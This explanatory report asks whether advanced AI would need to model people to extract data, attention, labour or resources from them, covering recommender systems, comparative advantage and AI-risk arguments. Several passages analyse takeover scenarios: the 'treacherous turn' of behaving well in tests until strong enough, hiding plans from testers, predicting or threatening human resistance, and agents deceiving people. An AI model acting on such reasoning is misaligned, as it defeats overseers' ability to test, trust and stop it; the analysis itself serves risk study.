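# Whether advanced AI systems would need to model people in order to extract value from them

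## What counts as extracting value from people, and what counts as modelling them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the firms that run them depend on things that people supply, such as data, attention, money and work. How much a system has to know about people to obtain these things is an open question. The answer matters for safety, because a system that can obtain them without information about people calls for different safeguards than one that has to study people first.

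A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, usually to maximise a measured response such as watching or clicking. Suppose one picks a single video each day for one viewer, scoring 1 if she watches to the end and 0 if she does not. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) used the same rule for a simulated recommender. The system may not need any information to score points, since a viewer will finish some videos however it picks them. Or it could keep count of which kinds of video have scored 1. It could also use information about what viewers in general tend to finish, what this viewer finishes on a weekday night, or her belief that she has an exam on Friday and her desire to put off revising. Whether the system needs a model depends on which of these counts as one.

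### What people supply, and how a system can get it

The viewer supplies attention, and also data in the form of a record of what she watched. People also supply money and labour, such as labelling the examples from which many systems learn. They grant permissions and access, such as a password or approval to run a program on a company's computers. On the largest scale, they control land, energy and matter. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on moral failures in AI systems, lists three of these as disputed: the trade in users' attention, the uncompensated use of their data, and the reliance of many AI systems on poorly paid workers, often in low- or middle-income countries. The categories overlap. For example, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of audits of algorithms, describes what users contribute to recommender systems as "data labor".

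Extracting value here means obtaining any of these things from people, whether or not they gain by it. *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, a philosophical paper on work, similarly distinguishes a neutral sense of "exploitation", the extraction of benefits from some source, from the moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weak defence, but it is mainly concerned with the moral sense, in which exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, even if both sides come out ahead. This report uses a neutral sense because fairness, though important, is a poor guide to how much a system has to know. A recommender that finds videos the viewer loves might use exactly the same information as one that keeps her up against her better judgment.

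A system can get value from people in three ways. It can take value without the person choosing anything, as when the recommender logs the moment the viewer stops watching a video, perhaps without her knowledge. It can trade, as when she exchanges half an hour of her time for half an hour's enjoyment. Or it can exploit an error in her judgment, as when a cliff-hanger keeps her watching to the end of something she would, on reflection, rather have skipped.

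Taking is hard to distinguish from trading when people do not know what they are handing over. *Problematic Machine Behavior* cites a study of Facebook users in which only 23% of participants came close to the actual value of their personal data, which was about $1 a month, estimated from the company's 2016 advertising revenue. Agreeing to terms of service is some sort of bargain, but users may not know what the data they give up is worth.

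How much a seller needs to know also varies from trade to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from the philosopher John Locke. A merchant may justly sell corn at a high price in a port close to famine, because that is the market price there. But a seller may not justly charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. Locke was concerned with justice, but the cases also differ in what the seller has to know. The corn merchant needs to know about conditions in the port, while the anchor seller needs to know that a particular captain is in trouble.

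Gorman and Armstrong distinguish trading with a person from exploiting her errors. They define her preferences as what she values, and her irrationalities as the systematic ways in which her behaviour fails to serve those preferences. Together these determine her policy, the rule that links her situation to what she does. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system of limited power can and must offer a decent trade if it knows only her preferences, and that if it knows only her irrationalities, it can and must exploit those. The "must" depends on the limited power, since a strong enough system could instead take what it uses.

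A system's knowledge of a person may also not separate her preferences from her compulsions. A viewing log records that a viewer finished a cliff-hanger, but not whether she enjoys suspense or just cannot stop watching, and both explanations predict the same behaviour tomorrow. Gorman and Armstrong accept, based on earlier work, that nobody can deduce preferences from policy alone. A recommender scored on finished videos does not need to make the distinction, so it could be trading with the viewer or exploiting her without representing which it is doing.

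### Learning with a model and learning without one

*Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook on systems that learn from rewards, defines a model broadly as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Similarly, a model of people is information inside a system from which one can predict how people would respond to what the system might do.

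Reinforcement learning methods are either model-based or model-free. In model-based learning, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the system first estimates from data how the environment changes and what rewards follow, and then plans using that estimate. A model-free system skips the first step and learns directly, by trial and error, what to do or what each action is worth.

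A model-free recommender can be very simple. It keeps one number V for each kind of video and, after showing a video of that kind, adjusts the number by the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the day's score (1 or 0) and α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. If the number for cookery is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a finished cookery video raises it to 0.55 and an abandoned one lowers it to 0.45. On most days the system picks the kind with the highest number. Now and then it tries another, in case early bad luck has put it off something good.

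This number is also a prediction, because in this example the reward and the human response are the same event. If it settles at 0.6, it amounts to a forecast that the viewer will finish six cookery videos in ten. But suppose the firm starts rewarding new subscriptions instead of finished videos. The old numbers are now of little help, because they recorded what earned the old reward. A system that models how the viewer responds to free trials, prices and reminders can use its existing model to work out a new plan.

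A system can also model one part of its world and not another. A tic-tac-toe program programmed with the rules can compute the position each of its moves would create. If it learns purely by trial and error which positions tend to end in a win against its opponent, it has a model of the board but not of the opponent. An advanced AI might, in principle, have a rich world model (information about how its environment changes in response to its actions) that covers chips, power grids and chemistry but not people, and learn to deal with people by trial and error.

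### Five levels of modelling

The classification below is this reference's own and sorts systems by what they hold about people. The last column applies each level to the daily video.

| Level | What the system holds about people | How it picks the day's video |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Nothing | At random, or by a fixed rule |
| Trial and error | A running score for each of its own actions | It repeats the kinds of video that have paid off |
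| Population model | How people in general, or a group of them, respond | Students tend to finish short videos on weekday evenings, so it picks a short one |
| Individual model | The traits or current state of one person | This viewer has abandoned every long video this week, so it picks a short one |
| Theory of mind | One or more people's beliefs and desires, as explanations of what they do | She believes the exam is on Friday and wants to avoid revising, so it picks something that feels like study |

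A fixed rule at the first level can contain a lot of someone else's knowledge. If the firm's staff notice that nearly everyone finishes videos of kittens and write "show kittens" into the software, the staff have a model of people but the software doesn't.

Albrecht and Stone's (2017) survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the history of interaction and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, type of behaviour or goals. By that standard, modelling starts at the third level. The survey's oldest example is "fictitious play", a procedure from 1951 in which each player of a game predicts the other from the frequencies of the other's past moves. It involves no psychology, yet it is an individual model. It takes about as much work as trial and error, but the player counts the other side's moves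 rather than what their own moves earned.

The difference between modelling a population and modelling an individual is also a matter of degree, since a firm can divide people into smaller and smaller groups until some have only one member. As a workable test, a system models an individual if information about that person alone, such as that they had a bad week, changes its prediction.

"Theory of mind" needs the most care, because people often use the term for any skill at dealing with others. Premack and Woodruff (1978, online 2010), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, say an individual has one if he attributes mental states to himself and others. They call it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because it can be used to predict behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, stress how much an animal can do without one. A chimpanzee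 that sees pursed lips and bristling hair can recognise a threat display, expect a charge and get out of the way without thinking about what the other animal feels. They argue that even deception can rely on behavioural patterns of this kind.

Povinelli and Vonk use an imagined test to show what a theory of mind adds. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then sees people wearing these buckets over their heads for the first time. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she must be drawing on her own experience of seeing, because she has never observed how people wearing the buckets behave.

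Similarly, suppose that in the video case the college moves the exam to next month and the viewer has not yet heard. A system that tracks her beliefs would predict that she will keep avoiding her revision tonight and relax once she hears, even if no earlier log included a postponed exam. A system with only her viewing history could not adjust its predictions until her behaviour changed.

A system can meet a higher one of these five levels without meeting all the lower ones. For example, it could attribute beliefs and desires to shoppers in general ("people who think a sale ends tonight buy sooner") without tracking any individual shopper.

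### Models that nobody designed

In classical model-based learning, engineers decide where the model sits and how the system learns it, so nobody has to search for it. A neural network can also develop a model that nobody designed, spread through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a well-known case from 2017. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activity tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind.

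Li and colleagues require more than good performance before they say that a network has a model. A simple function must be able to compute the modelled quantity from the network's internal state. The quantity should not be just as easy to compute from the raw input, or be part of the output the task requires. For the model to matter, changing it should also change what the network does. A program that looked up every possible sequence of moves in a table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. The table would seem to count as a model under Sutton and Barto's broad definition. This disagreement matters little in practice when the thing being modelled is a person, since no table could list every situation a person might face.

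A more serious gap is that Li and colleagues define only what it takes to represent the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions for later work. The review neuron detects that a customer is angry but does not predict what a refund would do, so by the definition used here it is only part of a model of people.

Implicit models can also cover the effects of actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent built without an explicit world model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They could still tell from the agent's internal activity where it was going to push boxes several moves later, and they could steer it by altering those internal plans. Sokoban involves no other people, so the case shows only that the label "model-free" describes how engineers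 built and trained a system, not what the system ends up containing.

The label is also loose because many model-free methods store past experience in a "replay buffer" and learn from it repeatedly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that one can regard this buffer as an implicit model. A recommender's log of past viewing is a similar record. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, also describes hybrid systems, in which engineers embed parts of the modelling and planning procedure in a larger network and then train the whole network for its final output.

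So even if designers need not give an AI a model of people, the AI may still have one.

### Three questions in one

"Would an advanced AI need to model people?" can mean whether it must model them to get any value from them at all. One clear case of an AI getting a certain kind of value without a model shows that a model isn't necessary for that kind, but not how much value the AI can get without one.

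A separate question is whether a better model lets an AI extract more value, extract it faster, or keep extracting it in new situations. In games such as chess, according to Albrecht and Stone, the dominant approach was to assume a perfect opponent, which requires no knowledge of the actual one. Researchers then recognised that real players have biases and limits, and that a program could do better still by modelling them. For an AI that deals with people, the improvement could depend on whether it is extracting attention, money or matter, and the model itself requires data and computing.

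The remaining question is which kind of model helps a system extract value from people. Even if knowledge of people greatly increases that value, almost all of the increase might come from knowing how people in general respond, without information about any individual or any representation of what anyone believes.

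## Would an advanced AI ignore people, use them up or trade with them?

How much an advanced AI would need to know about people depends partly on what it would do with them. A system that hires people needs different information from one that drives them off their land, and a system that never deals with them might not need any. Writers on AI risk have predicted all of these outcomes, but have mostly argued about which is likely, not how much knowledge each would take.

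### The indifference view

On the indifference view, an advanced AI would have no particular interest in people, for good or ill. The best-known statement of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who said in 2008 that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. He was imagining an AI that could build machines atom by atom and think so much faster than humans that people would have no time to react. He thought such an AI would not bother with robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

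Yudkowsky later made the same point with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It hates nobody, but if it leaves a person alive, it gives up the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. The example appears in a list of claims that Caplan (2016) quotes and answers. Caplan, an economist, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found other items on the list too full of jargon to judge.

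*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a reason to expect an advanced AI to be indifferent to people and a reason to worry about that indifference. The first is the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Evolution gave people an interest in loyalty and reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about either. A very intelligent system could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The second is the "instrumental convergence thesis", that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, the sand-counting system can count more grains if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival.

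Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turns these ideas into an argument about extinction, which the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) sets out step by step. The first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. It could easily have goals unlike any human's, and it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. People "consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" and depend on many more. So the AI could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction. The argument concludes only that this could happen, and the blog calls it highly speculative.

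### Not caring is different from not affecting or not predicting

The indifference view concerns what an AI cares about. An AI that is indifferent to people could still harm them, and it could still need to predict what they will do.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares take up an informal argument by Bostrom and others that an AI with a harmless goal can do great harm through the side effects of pursuing it. People who drain a marsh to build houses usually have nothing against the frogs that die as a result. Similarly, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would freeze life on Earth, even if it never acted on people directly. The Sun holds far more energy than the living things on Earth do, but that would not protect them, because an indifferent AI could use both. It would have reason to take the energy in living things if that energy exceeded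 the energy needed to collect it.

An AI could ignore people or use them up without any information about them, as long as they could not stop it. But people can cut off a data centre's power, retrain a system, pass a law or build a rival AI. An AI that is vulnerable to these responses has a reason to predict them, whatever its goals are.

Bostrom's own account of how an AI might take over involves a lot of this kind of prediction. One objection is that developers could test an AI in a closed environment before releasing it. He replies that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would behave well in the tests so that people let it out, and would show its real goals only once it was too strong for people to stop. He calls this the "treacherous turn". Philosophical Disquisitions compares it to a good pool player who loses a few games on purpose so that someone will bet heavily against him.

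The AI would have to know what its testers believe, just as the hustler has to know what his victim believes. A system could learn by trial and error to behave well in tests, because its developers reward good behaviour. But it could not learn when to stop that way, because it may get only one attempt at taking over. It would have to predict how people would respond to something they had never seen. Bostrom also considers an AI that comes across a treacherous way of achieving its goals, with no long deception beforehand. That AI would need less skill at hiding its intentions, but it would still need some idea of whether people could stop it.

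So an AI that is indifferent to people might still have to study them closely, at least while it is weak.

### The forecast that an AI would cooperate or keep away

Some critics of these arguments expect that even a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its makers' goals, would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. They point out that species and human groups with conflicting goals often do the same. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops, they swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and most never think about plankton. Destroying an opponent also tends to get harder as the conflict goes on, because desperate people find ways to hit back. More power would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so its power alone does not determine which it would do.

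This last point is correct, but it makes the outcome depend entirely on how much effort and resources each option would take, and we learn little about that by counting friendly or distant relationships in nature. People leave most sea creatures alone partly because they have had no use for the space those creatures live in. They are just as indifferent to many rainforest animals, but have destroyed many of those animals' forests. The critics accept that indifference can be deadly, but say that this depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to master the board game Go might never disturb anyone, whereas one that wanted to make the Earth perfectly spherical would.

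The Go example is less reassuring than it looks. If the AI always has a use for more computing power, it also has a use for more land and electricity. It would be more likely to leave people alone if it had a goal it could finish, or if it could get what it needed more easily elsewhere.

An AI that avoided people would still need some information about them. A swimmer avoiding jellyfish only needs to know where they are and that they sting, but people can follow an AI, investigate it and change the rules, and they might find its avoidance suspicious. An AI that wanted to be left alone would therefore need to know what alarms people.

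### The replacement argument

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues against the common hope that an AI would keep people because it found them useful or interesting. It gives the example of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed that an AI that liked simple explanations would love people because they are so good at finding them. It also criticises the AI company xAI's plan to build an AI that values truth and curiosity, which rests on the theory that people produce truths and are interesting.

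The supplement tests this kind of reasoning on an AI that values symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, and they make a lot of symmetrical car wheels. But the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical, or into factories that produce symmetrical objects faster. Even if it valued human symmetry in particular, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources. It would have no reason to keep the present population free and healthy.

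Being useful to people gives an animal only limited protection. People keep hens because they have no better way to get eggs, but factory farms keep them in whatever conditions produce the most eggs for the money. Farmers have also bred some chickens to grow so much breast meat that they cannot walk. People keep so many cattle only because they cannot yet make beef more cheaply without them, which several startups are trying to do. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and people keep many of the remaining horses because they like them.

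The argument assumes that people are not the best possible source of what the AI wants, that the AI can build a better one, that doing so would take fewer resources than keeping people, and that the AI does not care about people for their own sake. The first assumption is easy to accept for most things, since people did not evolve to write reports or generate electricity. Whether an AI could build something better, and how many resources that would take, are engineering questions with no general answer. The supplement acknowledges that synthetic meat is a hard problem with present technology.

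The argument is weakest where a system's goal refers to people. The recommender in the earlier example scores a point only when a real viewer finishes a video, so a more efficient machine cannot take the viewer's place. But the reply about symmetry in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement would apply here too. The recommender would score more points with viewers who had nothing else to do, so its need for viewers gives it no reason to want them to have good lives. According to the supplement, an AI will keep people alive and well only if it cares about them at least a little. Some writers think it might care, since AI systems learn from human writing, and people do care somewhat about weaker creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers know how to ensure that it will.

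Replacing people takes different knowledge from using them. A company that makes synthetic beef has to understand the chemistry of meat, but not how to calm a frightened cow. Similarly, an AI that replaced electricians would need to know more about wiring than about electricians. The less it needed people's cooperation, the less it would need to predict what makes them cooperate, though it would still need to predict how they would react to being replaced.

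### What AI systems still need from people

For now, AI systems depend on people. People staff and supply the factories that make their chips, and maintain the grids that provide their electricity. Customers and investors fund them. An AI system generally cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name, so a person or company must do so for it. Developers and regulators can decide whether to release a system, change it or shut it down.

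This dependence is a good reason to doubt that an AI could ignore people today, but it doesn't mean the AI has to model them. The firm that runs an AI system usually negotiates with the power company, so the system gets its electricity without needing any information about electricians. The AI needs information about people only where it deals with them directly.

AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often with access to tools) increasingly ask or pay people for what they need. A coding agent may have to ask its user to approve a command before running it. An agent with a budget can hire someone to do what it can't, such as collecting a parcel. Neither case requires much of a model of the person. The agent can describe a job, offer a price and raise it if nobody accepts, and it could learn by trial and error which requests users approve. It would need to know more about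 people to hire someone for less than they expected, or to get approval for something the user would normally refuse. In some cases, agents have deceived people to get what they needed.

An AI's dependence on people also protects them only while it lasts. Grace (2023), an essay on trade between people and ants, points out that an AI could become very powerful well before it could do everything people do. Such an AI would still need people to run the power stations, and it would have to pay, persuade or threaten them to keep working. It could do all three better if it could predict how people would respond. So an AI that took control early could need a better model of people than one that took control after it had learned to replace them.

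People could also lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, firms and governments have less reason to look after the people who used to do it. Voting and consumer choice could weaken too, because those with economic power can use it to influence politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy.

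Hardly anyone in this process needs a model of people. A firm that replaces its accountants has to compare their wages with the price of the software, and the software only has to do the accounts. Nobody has to foresee resistance, because each step is small and many people benefit from it at first. However, the argument is theoretical, and people would have time to respond while they still had votes and property. For instance, they could tax the owners of AI systems and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by the time most people saw the need for this, they would have less power to do it.

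### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humanity often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace disagrees with the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want and that we could simply take it if they did. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to a crack or checking a wall for smoke. People could kill ants and take their dirt and crumbs, but they couldn't force them to do this work.

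Grace also roughly estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and she raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging for themselves. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony can carry about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. So ants could sweep the cafeteria for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour.

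According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a simple exchange would help both sides. If ants understood that leaving the house now would get them a plate of honey in the garden, people would not have to poison them. An AI could talk to people, so Grace concludes that the comparison with ants fails here. She also thinks that people might stay useful in small ways for some time, if only by moving out of the way when asked. But she accepts that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas people may eventually have no such advantage over AI.

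One reply is that people can communicate with some animals but don't really trade with them. People train dogs and ride horses, but they also own these animals and decide which ones may breed. A dog that stars in films gets biscuits, however much money the films make. Beekeepers take honey and leave the bees a cheaper syrup. In Grace's defence, communication with animals is very limited. Many owners would reward a dog for not eating droppings on walks if they could explain the offer. Slavery is a harder case for her. Enslaved people could talk to their enslavers and could make and keep agreements, but they lacked the power to refuse. So communication makes trade possible, but it doesn't stop the stronger side from taking what it wants.

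What the stronger side wants to take also matters. People can take honey by force, and slaveholders could force people to pick cotton because it was easy to see how much each person picked. Careful or inventive work is harder to get from unwilling workers, because the person in charge may not be able to tell whether they are doing their best. That gives an AI a reason to pay for such work, but only while it can't do the work more cheaply itself.

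### Comparative advantage and its limit

Economists have a standard argument that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each make chips or write reports.

| | Chips per hour | Reports per hour | Chips given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is 100 times faster than the person at making chips but only 25 times faster at writing reports, so she has a "comparative advantage" in reports. In an 8-hour day she can write 16 reports or make 8 chips. The AI could write 16 reports in about 19 minutes, but in that time it could make 32 chips instead. Both are therefore better off if the AI trades her between 8 and 32 chips for the 16 reports. At one chip per report, she ends the day with 16 chips instead of 8, and the AI ends it with 16 more chips than if it had written the reports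 itself.

The argument compares trading with being left alone, so it doesn't show that the AI would do better by trading with the person than by taking the resources that keep her alive. She needs food, space, clean air and a tolerable temperature, and the AI might have other uses for the land and energy that provide them. Suppose it could take these resources without any effort or loss. Keeping her at work saves it 32 chips a day, so trading is better for the AI only if her resources would yield it fewer than 32 chips a day. If they could power a machine that makes 40, the AI would gain 8 more chips a day by taking them. The limit is lower than 32 if she has to be paid more than her upkeep, and higher if taking her resources would require effort or cause losses, perhaps because she would fight for them.

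Progress in AI makes this worse for the person even if she works as well as ever. Suppose the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs. Her 16 reports still save it 32 chips, because it could now write them in a tenth of the time but also make chips ten times as fast. But suppose it also gets ten times as much out of every acre and every unit of electricity. If the resources that sustain her used to be worth 5 chips a day to the AI, they are now worth 50, which is more than the 32 she saves it, so it would do better without her.

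Running more copies of the AI makes its time less scarce, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because the copies need chips and electricity and so compete for the resources that people use. There is also no trade if the person can't produce anything the AI wants. And if there were a 1% chance each day that she would sabotage the AI and make it lose 3,200 chips, the expected daily loss would be 32 chips, which is all that her work saves it.

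Some people who expect comparative advantage to protect human jobs accept that it could fail if people had to outbid AIs for land and electricity. But if the person in the example owns her land, and the AI has to respect that, she can charge it up to 40 chips a day in rent. The AI's better use for the land makes her richer, as long as she can buy food elsewhere. So being outbid is most dangerous for people who own nothing, or whose property rights the AI can ignore.

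### Promises that each side can check

Most trades also need trust. Two sides that swap goods on the spot rely on each other only briefly, but when one side delivers first, as when someone works for a month before getting paid, it has to trust the other to follow through. Bostrom notes that an agent can miss out on good deals if potential partners don't trust it to keep its side. He suggests that the agent might make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others verify the change. Agents that could openly change their own goals in this way could use the ability to enforce deals with each other.

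People can't rewrite their goals on demand or let others inspect their minds, and at present they can't reliably read an AI's final goals either. AIs that could inspect each other might therefore find it easier to trade among themselves than with people.

The problem is most serious for a proposed bargain in which humanity helps an AI while it is weak in return for a small share of what it controls later. By the time the AI has to hand over that share, it no longer needs anything from the people it made the promise to. Until then, an AI that meant to keep the bargain would make the same promise and behave the same way as one that meant to break it. Philosophical Disquisitions makes a similar point about the treacherous turn, which no amount of good behaviour in tests could rule out. If people did have a way to check the promise, they could probably use it to check whether the AI's other goals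 were safe, and would have less need of the bargain. An AI that meant to keep its promise would have a reason to help them develop such a check.

Ordinary trade mostly relies on institutions instead. A buyer can leave money with a third party, who releases it when the work arrives. Two sides can start with small deals and move on to larger ones, and courts can enforce a contract between strangers. These arrangements greatly reduce what an AI would have to know, since the person it hires can trust the third party without trusting the AI. However, they work only while someone can make the AI keep its promises.

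### What each course requires the AI to know

An AI that harmed people as a side effect wouldn't need to know anything about them if they were powerless to stop it. If they could resist effectively, it would have to predict how. General knowledge would often be enough, since almost anyone would object to losing their water supply. The AI would need more specific knowledge to hide its plans from a particular team of testers, because it would have to keep track of what they believed and what would make them suspicious.

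An AI much stronger than people may be able to overcome their resistance without predicting it in detail. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI acts so quickly that there is no human response to predict. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents would need to know who controls the power supply, how quickly people can organise and what they would give up to stop it. It could not learn much of this by trial and error, because a failed attempt would warn people and might lead them to shut it down. The AI that most needs a model of people may therefore be one that can challenge them but can't be sure of winning.

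To trade with people, an AI would have to find out what they want, but it could do this crudely, by making offers and repeating the ones people accept. A better model of people would help it offer things nobody had thought to ask for, or give less in return. If no court or third party could guarantee the deal, the AI would find it harder to be believed, and would have to know what people take as evidence of good faith. This knowledge would be just as useful to an AI that intended to cheat them.

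## How do platforms obtain data and attention, and what do they know about their users?

An AI can get value from people by making offers and repeating the ones they accept. Recommender systems already do this billions of times a day. When someone opens a video app, the app offers them a few videos and records how they respond to each.

### From one swipe to the next

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user gets about 400 videos in their feed, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app. The platform makes money from adverts, commissions on products sold in videos, and virtual gifts that viewers send to live-streamers, so it earns more the longer people stay.

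The app logs what each user watches, likes and shares. The system uses this log to compute a list of numbers for each user (an "embedding") that summarises the kinds of content the user has responded to. When the user opens the app or swipes, the system narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. It predicts how long the user would watch each one and whether they would like or share it, and combines these predictions into a single score. The firm decides how much each prediction counts, based on its business goals. The system then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone, logs the response, and uses it to update its numbers.

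Matrix factorization, a method Netflix used about ten years ago, shows how such numbers can predict behaviour. In this invented example, the figures in the table show the share of each video that each person watched, and the numbers in brackets are the ones the system has learned.

| | Bread-making (1.0, 0.0) | Football (0.0, 1.0) | Stadium food tour (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.9, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
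| Ben (0.1, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Chloe (0.7, 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.60 | Not yet shown |

To predict how much of the food tour Chloe would watch, the system multiplies her first number by the video's first number, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results. This gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.72, so it predicts that she would watch 72% of the video.

The system starts with random numbers. Each time a viewer watches a share r of a video, it adjusts the viewer's numbers u by the rule

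u ← u + α(r − p)v

where p is the share it predicted, v is the video's numbers, and α sets the speed of learning, as before. It adjusts the video's numbers in the same way. After many such adjustments, the predictions come close to the log. Chloe's numbers come from how she responded to the first two videos, and the food tour's numbers come from how Ana and Ben responded to it.

The system has no information about what bread or football is. It would make the same prediction whether Chloe watched the food tour because she was hungry or because her father used to take her to matches. This is an individual model, the fourth of the five levels described earlier, because information about Chloe alone changes the prediction. It isn't a theory of mind, because nothing in it represents what she believes or wants. It also relies heavily on data about other people, since the system could not predict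 whether Chloe would watch the food tour if nobody else had watched it.

### How much the knowledge adds

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much people would watch on Netflix if it chose its recommendations in simpler ways. It fits a model of viewers' choices to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. The model computes each person's current preferences from the ordered history of what they have watched, so it doesn't have to store separate numbers for every user.

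| How Netflix picks recommendations | What it uses about people | Engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing | 84 |
| By popularity | What people in general watch | 88 |
| Matrix factorization | Each person's past choices | 96 |
| Current system | Each person's past choices, with newer methods | 100 |

Netflix would keep an estimated 84% of its engagement if it chose recommendations without any information about people. Viewers could still search for titles and see the row of shows they had already started. Knowing what is popular adds 4 percentage points, and knowing about individuals adds another 12. These estimates come from a model, and most of the people who made them work for Netflix. But the model predicted fairly well how viewers switched between titles in a separate randomised experiment, with a correlation of 0.86.

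Knowledge of users seems to matter more on an app where people mostly watch whatever comes next. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million of them. Over a month, these users spent 35% less time on the app than the others. That is a large loss for a firm that sells advertising, but the random feed still kept about two-thirds of people's time. So a platform can get a lot of attention with a feed that uses no information about the viewer, and considerably more with a personalised one.

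### What the firm knows and what the algorithm knows

A firm can also find out what works without knowing why. In an A/B test, it shows two versions of a feature to different groups of users and keeps the one that gets the better response. The test works just as well whether or not the staff have a theory about why users prefer one version. The firm is using trial and error, even if the algorithm it is testing contains detailed models of individuals.

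Staff can also understand things that the algorithm doesn't. In 2022, the platform that Luo and colleagues studied asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, it slightly raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, stopping the boost for each user after one reminder. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

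According to Luo and colleagues, the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities and rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it had little data to correct the estimate. Users' responses to the reminders provided that data, and the system then recommended more videos of the same kind. The staff knew that the reminders asked people to put down their phones, but the algorithm only had data on how people responded to them. Luo and colleagues inferred this explanation from what the platform recommended afterwards, and the effect is surprisingly large for a single boosted video. The firm presented the campaign as a service to users' health, but it also used the campaign to study its ranking system, and it makes more money when people stay up.

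### Mining, labour and fracking

In 1971, the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent argue in *Push and Pull* (2024) that platforms help by working out what people want and searching far more material than anyone could look through. But platforms also let advertisers and influencers put things in front of people, and an advert often takes the place of something the user would rather have seen. A more accurate model of the user can improve both the search results and the targeting of adverts.

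*Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) argues that it is misleading to think of attention as a limited resource. Psychologists have looked for a fixed limit on how much the mind can process and haven't found one, though they have found that simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. On this account, platforms get attention by building habits that bring people back, and use the resulting data to adjust the design so that the habits continue. A platform that depends on habits has to change its users to some extent, not just use up attention they already had.

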